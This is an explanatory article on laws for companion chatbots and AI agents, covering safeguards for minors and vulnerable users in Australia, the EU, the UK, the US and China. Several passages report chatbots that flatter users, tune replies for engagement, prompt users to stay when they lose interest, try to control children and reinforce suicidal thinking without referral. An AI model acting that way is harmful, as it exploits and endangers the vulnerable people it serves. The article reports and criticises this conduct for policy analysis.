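# Regulation of AI companion chatbots and AI agents, with safeguards for minors and vulnerable users

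## Companion chatbots, AI agents and the harms that brought regulation

A companion chatbot is one that a company designs, or a user adopts, for a continuing personal relationship such as friendship, romance or emotional support. Well-known examples are Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Nomi. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini help with many tasks, from homework to translation, though some people confide in them too. An AI agent plans steps and uses tools to take actions, such as buying something or sending a message, with little human input. The company that offers any of these systems to the public is the provider, or the "operator" in some US laws.

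Until recently, lawmakers saw little to regulate in companion chatbots. The EU's AI Act treated them as a low-risk use of AI and required only basic transparency from their providers. This view changed within about six months, according to *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026). Australia, California and New York all introduced enforceable rules between August and November 2025, after several deaths and other incidents that involved chatbots.

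### How a companion chatbot works

A companion chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. The provider can use a model built by another firm. In 2024 Character.AI announced, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, that it would make more use of other firms' models and put more effort into post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how the finished model replies. Most of what makes a companion feel like a particular person comes from the parts that developers add around the model.

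The first of these is a persona, which in its simplest form is a page of written instructions that the software places ahead of every conversation, out of the user's sight. *AUGUSTUS* (2025), a research paper on chatbot memory, includes an example that instructs the model to speak and think in the character's voice throughout and never state that it is an AI. On Character.AI, users write many of the characters themselves. A feature called Lorebook, which AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* dates to 2026, lets them attach backstories that carry over from one chat to the next. A provider can also train a personality into the model, which RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as more robust than instructions alone. A trained personality is also slower to undo, since changing it takes another round of training, while a provider can rewrite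 instructions in minutes.

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so a chatbot's software has to store pieces of past conversations and add the relevant ones to the model's input. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) describes a system that only looks up stored memories while the user is chatting, which takes little computation. Once the user is inactive, the system reviews the session, extracts lasting facts and a profile of the user's personality, and merges them with its stored memories. Companion developers treat memory as central to the product. In *ZifaMem*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write that people judge a companion by whether it sustains "emotional continuity". Their structured memory raised scores for emotional intelligence by 11.4% compared with giving the model the whole chat history, although another language model did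 the scoring and the developers were testing their own product.

Users cannot easily tell how much of this machinery works. For *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) built a companion called Lita and ran it for a month with nine colleagues at their Tokyo consultancy. Lita kept the last 20 turns of conversation, up to 100 facts about each user, a model of the user's habits, and a first-person account of how it had changed. When the researchers later audited the records, they found that the habits model and the first-person account had never accumulated anything, because the software compared entries by splitting them at the spaces between words, and Japanese text has none. The habits model had discarded 73.6% of its observations, yet the colleagues gave a middling score to the statement that Lita understood their interests. Six of the nine described Lita as someone they did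 not really know yet. Nine office workers are too small a sample to support conclusions about companion users in general, but the audit shows why a regulator who wants to know what a companion stores about people has to ask for logs and source code rather than rely on users' impressions.

Providers also tune companions on signs of user approval. The clearest public account, though an old one, is *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* by Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), who worked for the company behind Chai. They used signals from users' behaviour in the app to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how engaging a reply will be. The chatbot then drafted several replies, and the system discarded those that scored low. In trials on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention, the share of users who come back,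 rose by more than 30%. Neither measure can distinguish people who enjoy the conversation from people who cannot leave it. The system only selected among replies, but the company planned to retrain the chatbot itself repeatedly on its latest conversations. Chai Research is open about the commercial motive, and its *Applied Research* page credits better AI with gains in "monetization and engagement".

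Finally, many companions message users without being prompted. Lita ran a loop every three minutes for each user, which picked a trigger, such as a stored memory, and drafted a message. A separate call to the language model then determined whether to send it, with instructions to hold back when in doubt. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) calls this initiative the key difference between companionship and answering questions, but also the ability most prone to overstepping unless users can set its frequency, topics and quiet hours. A single line of instructions can prompt similar initiative within a conversation. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) prints the full prompt for a research chatbot named Day, which includes a profile of the user and a list of shared memories, and directs the model to notice when the user is losing interest and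 "bring them back in".

### Where companions, assistants and agents meet

Other chatbots have each of these parts too. General-purpose chatbots now store memories and adapt to the user, and many write in the first person, which Fraser and colleagues note encourages users to treat them as people. The two still differ mostly in how providers market them. Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026), researchers at Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, used this distinction when they surveyed children for *Talking to machines*. They counted a product as a companion if its maker marketed it mainly for friendship, emotional support or romance, and as an assistant if its maker marketed it for tasks. But half of the children who had used an assistant had used it for personal or social reasons, such as talking about their feelings or asking for advice on their mental health.

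AI agents are also becoming part of companionship, though the evidence here concerns what developers are building for, not yet what most people do. *DyadMem* (2026), a test of long-term memory, uses invented "power users" who give an assistant everyday tasks, expect it to follow up unprompted, rely on it for health and money matters, and ask its opinion before they act. The whole-home architecture combines emotional companionship and household services in a single system with shared memory. One program could then hold a user's confidences and also be able to spend their money or write to their friends. Such an agent may itself take steps that a companion chatbot could only persuade the user to take.

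### How many people use them

The most careful figures for children come from the eSafety survey. Herbert and colleagues questioned 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 living in Australia between 2 February and 4 March 2026. They found that 78% had used an AI assistant, 8% had used an AI companion, and 79% had used at least one of the two. eSafety estimates that the 8% represents about 200,000 children. One in five of those who had used an assistant or companion did so at least daily.

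A market research panel supplied the sample through parents who had signed up to take surveys. Quotas and weighting matched the sample to the population on age, sex, region and area income, but they cannot correct for other differences between families who take surveys and those who don't. The children reported their own use, and Herbert and colleagues suspect that some hid their companions from their parents, which would make the 8% figure too low. That 8% is only about 156 children, so finer breakdowns of companion users rest on small numbers. The survey's timing is a strength because fieldwork ended days before new Australian rules for AI services took effect on 9 March 2026, providing a baseline for measuring the rules' effects in later surveys.

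Herbert and colleagues found that companion use was more common among children with a disability, especially a diagnosed mental health condition, and among teenagers who were not heterosexual. One in five of the children who had used either kind of chatbot reported at least one potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction. The most common was a chatbot "attempting to control them in some way" (13%), which could mean anything from nagging to coercion, and 6% reported harmful advice.

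Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a study of young people's AI use in November 2026. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports online surveys of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, while Antipov (2026), in *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*, gives the exact number as 15,925 and the dates as 28 May to 21 August. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who had used it as a companion also reported more loneliness, but the researchers warn that a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether the loneliness led to the chatbot use or resulted from it.

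Age and country explain some of the gap between 33% in one survey and 8% in the other, but the difference in what they asked probably explains more. eSafety counted named products, while Gallup counted a way of using AI, whatever the product. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, a 2025 survey of Americans aged 13 to 17, used a still wider definition and found a share of 72%. ForkLog's *One-Third of American Teens Use Chatbots for Social Interaction* explains that ChatGPT or Claude could count as a companion in that survey if a teenager had used it for personal conversation even once. None of the three figures is wrong, but a legislator who quotes 72% to support a law on dedicated companion apps is describing a far larger group than the law would reach.

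Adults also use these systems. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) estimates that 27% of American adults who are online make significant emotional or social use of AI. Dedicated companion apps in English have more than 16 million daily and 68 million monthly users worldwide, according to Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025).

### The deaths that moved legislators

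The incidents that Fraser and colleagues list include several deaths. A Belgian father died after exchanges with a companion chatbot on Chai. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide after a sustained romantic exchange with a companion on Character.AI. Adam Raine died after using ChatGPT extensively during a period of acute distress.

The deaths are established, as are each person's earlier conversations with a chatbot. Surviving logs record what the chatbots wrote, but how to interpret it is open to dispute. Fraser and colleagues describe the Chai exchanges as having reinforced the man's suicidal thoughts, which is a judgement about the text and its effect. The claim that a chatbot caused or contributed to a death is an allegation, and plaintiffs have made such allegations in lawsuits against providers.

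A single case can rarely prove such an allegation, because nobody can observe what the person would have done without the chatbot, and the person may have turned to it because they were already in despair. The scale of use also makes the inference harder. Fraser and colleagues cite OpenAI's own estimate that 0.15% of activity on its platform involves suicidal thoughts or intent, and with some 800 million users they arrive at more than a million such conversations a week. (They call the 0.15% a share of interactions, but the calculation works only if it is a share of weekly users.) Among so many people in distress, some would die in any month even if the chatbot's replies had no effect or did some good. But coroners and doctors seldom record whether a person had been using AI, so there are probably more cases than are known.

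Fraser and colleagues accept that the deaths do not establish general causality. They treat them as "sentinel events", cases that reveal a plausible way for serious harm to occur. The same features recur: emotionally intense conversation, a chatbot presented as human-like, replies that strengthened a harmful belief, and no interruption or referral to human help. The last of these matters most for legislators because chat logs can show whether a chatbot pointed a suicidal user towards help. A failure to do so can by itself justify a rule requiring referral, even when no one can establish why the person died.

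The three cases also fit badly into any one category of law. Rules that protect only minors, defined in most of these laws as people under 18, would not have protected the Belgian father, and rules that cover only products marketed as companions would have left out ChatGPT. These gaps explain the interest in a wider class, the vulnerable user, who is at higher risk because of age, illness, distress, isolation or circumstance, whether for years or for a week.

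### The four concerns behind the new rules

Lawmakers worry about four kinds of harm. The first is age-inappropriate conversation, meaning sexual, romantic or violent talk with minors. Providers are supposed to prevent it through age assurance, which is any method of establishing a user's age, from self-declaration to checking a document. The second is harmful affirmation, in which a chatbot's reply endorses or encourages a dangerous belief, feeling or plan. This is more likely with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when that is untrue or against their interests. The third is a failed crisis response, which occurs when a provider has no working crisis protocol for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and acting on them. eSafety found that three of the four companion services it examined (Chai, Nomi and Chub AI) did not direct users to help even when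 they detected self-harm in a message. The fourth is manipulative engagement, which exploits people's emotions to keep them talking or paying. It can lead to emotional dependence, a reliance on the chatbot that harms the user or crowds out other people.

Governments use different legal tools against these harms. In Australia, companies draft industry codes that become legally binding on the industry once the eSafety Commissioner registers them. Some American statutes add a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue without waiting for a regulator. Fraser and colleagues want legislators to go further and impose a general duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps against any foreseeable harm. They argue that a list of specific requirements covers only the dangers its drafters thought of and does not address the power a company gains over people who depend on its product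 for intimacy.

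## The laws and bills in Australia, the EU, the UK, the US and China

Australia, China and several American states now apply rules written with companion or human-like chatbots in mind. The EU and the UK rely mostly on broader laws passed before companion chatbots attracted much attention. Many of the newest measures do not bind providers yet, because they are still bills or their main duties start in 2027 or later. In Australia and the UK, a bill that has passed Parliament becomes law only with Royal Assent, the formal approval in the monarch's name, and its duties can start long after that.

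| Place | Instrument | Status | Key dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | Age-Restricted Material Codes | In force | Three codes from 27 December 2025, six from 9 March 2026 |
| Australia | Digital Duty of Care legislation | Passed, main duties not yet in force | Passed 25 November 2026; duties start 12 months after Royal Assent |
| EU | AI Act | In force, with duties starting in stages | In force 1 August 2024; last high-risk duties start 2 August 2028 |
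| EU | Digital Services Act | In force | Fully applicable since 17 February 2024 |
| EU | KIDS Act | Proposed | 17 September 2026 |
| UK | Online Safety Act 2023 | In force | Royal Assent 26 October 2023; child safety duties since 25 July 2025 |
| US states | Companion laws of New York, California and Hawaii | In force | New York from November 2025, California from January 2026, Hawaii by September 2026 |
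| US states | Companion laws of nine other states | Passed | Take effect during 2027 |
| US federal | GUARD Act | Bill, approved in committee 22–0 | April 2026 |
| China | Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services | In force | Issued 10 April 2026, in force 15 July 2026 |

### Australia

Australia's current rules for chatbots are the Age-Restricted Material Codes, nine industry codes under the Online Safety Act 2021. They cover pornography, high-impact violence, and material about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. The regulator, eSafety, registered the industry's drafts after a public consultation because it judged that they offered "appropriate community safeguards", according to its factsheet *Age-Restricted Material Codes*. eSafety enforces the codes, and it made chatbots that can generate sexually explicit or otherwise harmful material one of its first priorities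 for 2026.

The codes took effect over several months, although people often give 9 March 2026 as the start date. Mondaq's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* lists 27 December 2025 as the start date for the three codes on hosting, internet access and search engines, and 9 March 2026 for the other six. Search engines had until 27 June to introduce some of their age checks, and app stores had until 9 September. An older group of codes and standards on unlawful material, such as child sexual exploitation, also applies.

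The government had meanwhile decided to move away from codes. An independent review of the Online Safety Act, led by the former consumer regulator Delia Rickard, credited the existing system with important protections but found that it could no longer cope with the scale and complexity of online harm, as the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* recounts. The system's rules mainly dealt with removing harmful material, and the government's wider safety expectations of companies were unenforceable. The review recommended a general duty of care instead, pointing to the UK and the EU, where services must look for risks to their users and manage them in advance.

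The Australian government published a draft bill on 8 September 2026, and the House of Representatives passed it on 28 October with 23 amendments. One, from the independent MP Kate Chaney, added certain chatbot behaviour to the harms the bill covers. In a speech the night before the bill passed, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called stories of people who regard a chatbot as their best friend a "wake up call" for Parliament.

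According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), this amendment covers only chatbots that simulate intimacy and also encourage or foster a child's dependence on them "in place of human relationships". News reports have tended to overstate it. For example, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) says the law will bar chatbots from building emotional intimacy with children. The amendment also does not stop children from using chatbots, as Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* points out.

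The bill was harder to pass in the Senate, where the government needed the Greens because the opposition Coalition opposed it. Sarah Henderson, the opposition's communications spokesperson, argued that the bill rested on "undefined concepts of harm" and threatened freedom of expression, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). The Senate inquiry also examined the vagueness of the duty, and its report, the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), has separate sections on the clarity of the standard, the definitions of harm and the burden on business. Henderson was a member of the committee, and its deputy chair was Sarah Hanson-Young, the Greens' communications spokesperson.

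The committee reported on 20 November. Four days later Communications Minister Anika Wells reached a deal with the Greens, and Parliament passed the bill on 25 November. In return for their votes, the Greens secured a private right of action and higher maximum fines. The law also provides for an external body to handle complaints. The right to sue was a substantial change. Tina Popa, a law lecturer quoted in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026), noted that the original framework aimed to prevent harm and gave people no dedicated way to seek compensation afterwards.

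The new duty does not apply yet. Under the September draft, Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), eSafety's new powers over "nudify" apps, which generate fake nude images, would begin the day after Royal Assent. The duty of care would begin after 12 months. The final version kept the 12-month wait for both the duty and the right to sue, according to Called It's *Australia chatbot liability* (2026). Since Parliament passed the bill on 25 November 2026, the duty cannot begin before late November 2027.

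The codes remain binding until then. Under the draft, the duty would begin on the same day that the part of the Online Safety Act supporting industry codes and standards was repealed. The draft had no clause to keep the existing codes in force afterwards. Information Age and Stan describe the final law as replacing the codes. If that timing holds, the six codes that started in March 2026 will have operated for just over 20 months.

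Providers must now build the specific safeguards that the codes require, but in about a year a court or eSafety will judge them by a more general standard. Much of the work should carry over, since a provider that already checks ages and blocks sexual material for children will find it easier to show that it has managed those risks. But complying with the codes will not by itself prove compliance with the new duty, which also covers harms that the codes left out.

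### The European Union

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without being copied into national law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules take effect in stages. The bans on certain practices, including some forms of manipulation, began on 2 February 2025, and the duties on makers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

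The stage originally due on 2 August 2026 included the strict duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that employers use to select job applicants. The EU postponed these duties through the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The delay to the high-risk rules does not affect most companion chatbots, because they fall outside the high-risk category. The requirement to tell people that they are dealing with an AI covers nearly all of them, and it kept its original date of 2 August 2026. A companion provider that waits for the high-risk rules before preparing would miss that date.

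The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since 17 February 2024, regulates online intermediaries, services that carry, store or help people find material from others. The Commission supervises the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and national regulators supervise most of the rest. The law suits a social network with a built-in chatbot much better than a standalone chatbot app, because the replies in a standalone app come from the provider's own system.

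Pressure for a law aimed at children grew in the European Parliament. In November 2025 its members voted by 483 to 92, with 86 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution calling for a common minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions. Parliament cannot formally introduce a law itself, but the Commission can, and it proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026.

The KIDS Act is at the start of the EU's legislative process. Parliament and the Council must each adopt a position and then agree on a single text, and either can change the proposal heavily. The Digital Services Act took nearly two years from proposal to adoption, and the AI Act took about three. Even if this negotiation went much faster, providers would remain under the existing laws through 2027, and the duties in new EU laws usually begin some time after adoption.

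### The United Kingdom

The UK has no law specifically about companion chatbots. Its main instrument is the Online Safety Act 2023, which Parliament passed to deal with social media, search engines and pornography sites. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes the codes of practice and enforces the Act. The duties on illegal content took effect on 17 March 2025, and those on protecting children from harmful material followed on 25 July.

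Ofcom first set out how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots in an open letter to providers in November 2024. The letter referred to cases such as the chatbots that Character.AI users had made to imitate two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Ofcom interprets the Act as covering services whose users can share content with one another, including chatbots they have made. A chatbot that searches several websites or databases can count as a search service. A tool that can generate pornography falls under the Act's rules on age checks.

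A chatbot can avoid all three descriptions. Ofcom regards it as outside the Act if it talks to one user at a time, does not let users share anything with each other, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography. An ordinary companion app can fit this description quite closely. This gap is hard to defend on grounds of risk, because emotional influence is likely to be strongest in the kind of private, continuing conversation that the Act leaves out. The gap exists because the Act's drafters, in the early 2020s, were concerned mainly with what users might find or receive from strangers.

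In February 2026 Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government announced that it would close the gap by making all chatbot providers follow the Act's duties on illegal content. It chose to amend the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament, rather than wait for a new one. The government also sought powers in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill to act quickly on the results of a consultation about children's lives online. The consultation opened in March and included questions about limits on children's use of chatbots.

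The two parts of this plan deal with different problems. The duties on illegal content cover material connected with crimes, such as encouraging suicide. They do not cover a chatbot that writes only lawful content but leads a lonely teenager to give up their friends. Any rule on that would have to come from the powers over children's services, and it would not cover adults in the same position.

### The United States: state laws

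American states have moved faster than Congress. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws on 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. New York added another law in October.

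New York's first law took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred providers from offering companion chatbots to minors unless they could show that the chatbot was not foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom objected that the bill might in practice ban minors from using chatbots altogether. Connecticut has since adopted a similar approach. According to Tobey and colleagues, its law forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of specified harmful interactions.

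A law may still leave important details open after it passes. In Colorado, the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, published proposed rules on 11 August 2026 to accompany the statute, and Tobey and colleagues expect that the rules may shape how the state enforces it. They also count at least eight state laws on chatbots that offer mental health care or present themselves as able to. Nevada, Utah and Illinois passed the first three, and Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont followed. A companion chatbot provider that offers a therapist character may therefore have to comply with two laws in the same state.

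### The United States: Congress and the dispute over state power

The leading US federal proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in October 2025. It would prohibit providers from offering AI companions to minors and require them to verify users' ages. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 22 votes to 0 in April 2026, an unusual level of agreement between the parties. The committee's approval allows the full Senate to consider the bill, but the Senate and the House of Representatives must still pass the same text and send it to the president. If they do not do so before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

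Rival bills would let minors use companions. The CHAT Act, from the Republican senator Jon Husted, would require age verification and a parent's consent for minors. The SAFE BOTS Act, a bipartisan House bill, relies mainly on notices, breaks and referrals to crisis services. Legislators disagree on whether to exclude children, involve their parents or make the product safer.

They also differ on what should happen to the state laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Congress can decide how far preemption extends, and can either let states set stricter rules than the federal law or prohibit them from doing so. The SAFE BOTS Act as introduced would displace state laws on the matters it covers.

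In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the provision, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome could also lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so Trump also asked for a proposal that Congress could enact.

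Supporters of preemption argue that AI services cross state borders and that a company should not have to follow up to fifty sets of rules. Large companies can pay lawyers to track them, but a small one may have to leave some states or shut down. Supporters also argue that the most restrictive state can set policy for the whole country, since providers prefer to build a single product, and that this could slow American companies competing with China.

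There is some basis for the complaint that state laws are inconsistent. Tobey and colleagues found that the twelve laws differ significantly in which products they cover and what they require. Five cover almost any program that simulates human conversation, while most of the others apply to programs that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over time. Colorado and Georgia expect providers to estimate users' ages, while in most states the rules for minors apply only if the provider knows that someone is under 18 or has good grounds to think so. But all twelve laws require a notice that the chatbot is an AI and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A provider can meet those two requirements in every state with one careful design, so it is easy to overstate the cost of complying with fifty different regimes.

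Opponents of preemption reply that Congress has talked about protecting children online for years while the states have passed laws. They argue that removing those laws before a federal replacement exists would leave users less protected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, made this argument when she turned against the ten-year ban in 2025. Opponents also want to be able to compare different approaches, because nobody yet knows which safeguards work. If Connecticut's test of a chatbot's capabilities proves unworkable, other states can avoid it, but a mistake in a federal ceiling would apply everywhere until Congress corrected it.

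There is some common ground, because Trump's order said that the proposal to Congress should not override state laws on child safety. But companion laws also protect adults. All twelve require crisis protocols for users in general, and New York's and Rhode Island's, according to Tobey and colleagues, impose no heightened duties when the user is a minor. A federal law that spared only child safety rules could keep a state's protections for minors but cancel its protections for suicidal adults. The wording of the exception will therefore matter as much to vulnerable adults as whether the federal law lets states set stricter rules.

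### China

China has a single set of national rules for this kind of service, the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services. "Anthropomorphic" here describes AI that imitates human personality and communication to interact emotionally with people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft for comment on 27 December 2025. The final version came out on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July.

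The measures are administrative rules, which bind providers but rank below statutes of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. The label "interim" means that the authorities expect to revise the measures with experience, but it does not set an expiry date. China's 2023 rules on generative AI are also labelled interim and are still the basis for regulating chatbots open to the public. Providers of companion chatbots must follow both sets of rules, as well as separate regulations on protecting minors online.

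China could act quickly because a regulator can issue such measures without a vote in the legislature. This process also gives providers and users fewer chances to contest a rule before it takes effect. Australia's draft went through a parliamentary inquiry and both chambers, and gained a right to sue that the government had not included.

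## Which systems the laws cover

Lawmakers have decided which chatbots to regulate in at least five ways. New York's 2025 law bases coverage on a system's purpose, and California's SB 243 bases it on a system's abilities. Colorado and several other states cover simulated conversation in general, while China covers sustained emotional interaction. Australia's codes apply to services that can produce restricted material, whether or not people use them as companions. The choice of approach matters most for general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that some people use as companions.

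### The definitions

New York's law, as set out in the State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" by remembering past sessions and preferences to personalise the exchange, asking emotional questions that go beyond answering the user, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. These criteria are joined by "and", so on a literal reading a system must meet all three, and a provider might escape the law by stopping its chatbot from asking, unprompted, how the user feels. The law excludes customer service systems, systems for a business's internal use, and any system "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency improvements or for research or technical assistance.

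The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes this definition as slightly broader than New York's because it does not require stored memories or unprompted questions. SB 243 exempts bots "used only for" listed purposes such as customer service, internal research and technical assistance. It also exempts some video game characters and some voice devices.

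Colorado's law covers AI systems open to the general public that mainly simulate "human conversation and interaction" through text, images or sound, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). It does not require a relationship with the user. Tobey and colleagues put Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska in the same group.

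Descriptions of Connecticut's law conflict. IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026) and Tobey and colleagues both describe it as covering any AI model that simulates human conversation in natural language. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes a narrower definition, limited to systems that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over time. A question-and-answer bot with no memory would be an AI companion under only the first description, so its provider would need to check the enacted text. The Forum adds that Connecticut, Nebraska and Idaho all narrow their laws with detailed exceptions, so the opening definition alone can make a law look broader than it is.

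According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), China's measures apply to services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Customer service, question-and-answer tools, work assistants, education and scientific research are exempt only if they don't involve that kind of interaction, so a chatbot that provides it isn't exempt just because the company calls it a study aid. The measures cover services offered to the public in China. They don't mention foreign providers, and Latham & Watkins thinks they are unlikely to apply to services run from abroad.

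The phrase "sustained emotional interaction" is the weak point of the Chinese definition. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* (2026) calls the phrase murky and notes that providers have to make much of the judgement themselves.

Australia's code for "designated internet services" puts chatbots in the same broad category as pornography sites and file storage services such as Dropbox. Fraser and colleagues explain that a chatbot falls under the code because it can generate harmful material or give access to it. Providers must assess the risk that their system will produce restricted material, and their duties increase with that risk. Platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, must also require their customers to comply with the code. This could help eSafety regulate a small developer who builds a companion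 on a downloaded model. Like the UK's duties on illegal content, the code does much less to address emotional dependence, which can develop without any restricted material.

The EU's proposed KIDS Act defines companion chatbots and general conversational chatbots separately but would impose the same duties on providers of both. If negotiators keep those duties the same, providers will have little reason to argue about which type they offer.

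### Why ChatGPT gets different answers

New York's exclusion and California's exemption are both meant for practical tools, but California's is narrower. New York's covers products that are "primarily" for a practical purpose, even if they have other uses, while California's covers products that are "only" for such a purpose. If nine in ten conversations with a chatbot concern work and the tenth is about a user's loneliness, the provider could still argue in New York that the chatbot is mainly a work tool. The tenth conversation would defeat the exemption in California.

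New York's exclusion depends on how the provider designs and markets its chatbot, while California's depends on how people use it. Because people use general-purpose chatbots for whatever they like, changing the advertisements would not help a provider qualify for California's exemption. The provider would have to stop its chatbot from holding personal conversations.

Fraser and colleagues conclude that SB 243 appears to cover ChatGPT but that New York's law may not. They want New York's ambiguity resolved in favour of coverage, because many of the most dramatic cases of harm involved general-purpose chatbots and because OpenAI has become more open about companionship as a use. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that ChatGPT should "act like a friend" if the user wants it to. Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reads New York's law as covering chatbots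 that act as companions as well as those built to be companions. That reading is hard to reconcile with the word "designed", unless a regulator treats memory and a warm manner as evidence of the designers' intent.

A chatbot that loses an exemption must still meet the main definition to count as a companion, and that definition is much easier to meet in California than in New York. Bass, Berry & Sims' *California Companion Chatbot Bill* advises companies that, outside the exemptions, a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether SB 243 covers it. The title of Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* reflects concern about this broad reach.

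### Four hard cases

The table applies four of the tests to products that were probably not lawmakers' main concern. The answers are interpretations of the definitions, and a court or regulator could disagree.

| Product | New York | California | Colorado and similar laws | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose chatbot that a lonely teenager confides in | Disputed | Probably covered | Probably covered | Unclear |
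| Homework tutor with a persona | Covered only if it also asks about feelings and personal life | Covered if it can also serve as company | Depends on the exceptions | Excluded unless the interaction becomes emotional and ongoing |
| Video game character | Covered if it meets the three-part test | Exempt only if it cannot leave the subject of the game | Depends on the exceptions | Covered if it offers ongoing emotional interaction |
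| Talking toy | Covered if it meets the three-part test | Probably covered if it remembers the child | Probably covered | Probably covered if it acts as a friend |

Under Australia's test, a provider's main duties depend on whether its product could produce sexual, violent or self-harm material, whatever the product's persona. The risk is low for a tutor that sticks to algebra but may be high for a toy connected to a poorly filtered model.

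The American definitions depend on the system, not on the relationship a particular user has formed with it. The same rules therefore apply whether a teenager confides in a chatbot or a classmate asks it only about chemistry. China's test could in principle take more account of what happens in the conversation, but Just Security identifies this kind of case as the hardest for the Chinese rules too, because a writing assistant can become a confidant even if nobody designed it to be one.

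SB 243 has no exemption for education as such. A tutor's developer could cite the exemption for "productivity and analysis related to source information", but would lose it if the tutor also chatted about a pupil's friendships. Designing the tutor to turn the conversation back to homework is safer than relying on the exemption, because the tutor then cannot meet social needs. New York's law is less likely to cover tutors. A tutor that remembers a pupil's mistakes but never asks about their feelings or home life does not meet two of the three parts of the definition, even if it has a charming persona.

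California's SB 243 exempts video game characters only if they are limited to replies about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a dialogue on other topics. A character with a fixed script easily meets these conditions, but one that runs on a large language model may not, because players will try to talk to it about other things. If a player mentions suicide and the character responds with sympathy and a helpline number, it has arguably discussed self-harm and could lose the exemption. A developer can avoid this problem by having the game display the helpline separately from the character's dialogue. It is also unclear whether the exemption covers phone games, because the law defines a video game as one played on an "electronic amusement device" or designed for a television or computer monitor.

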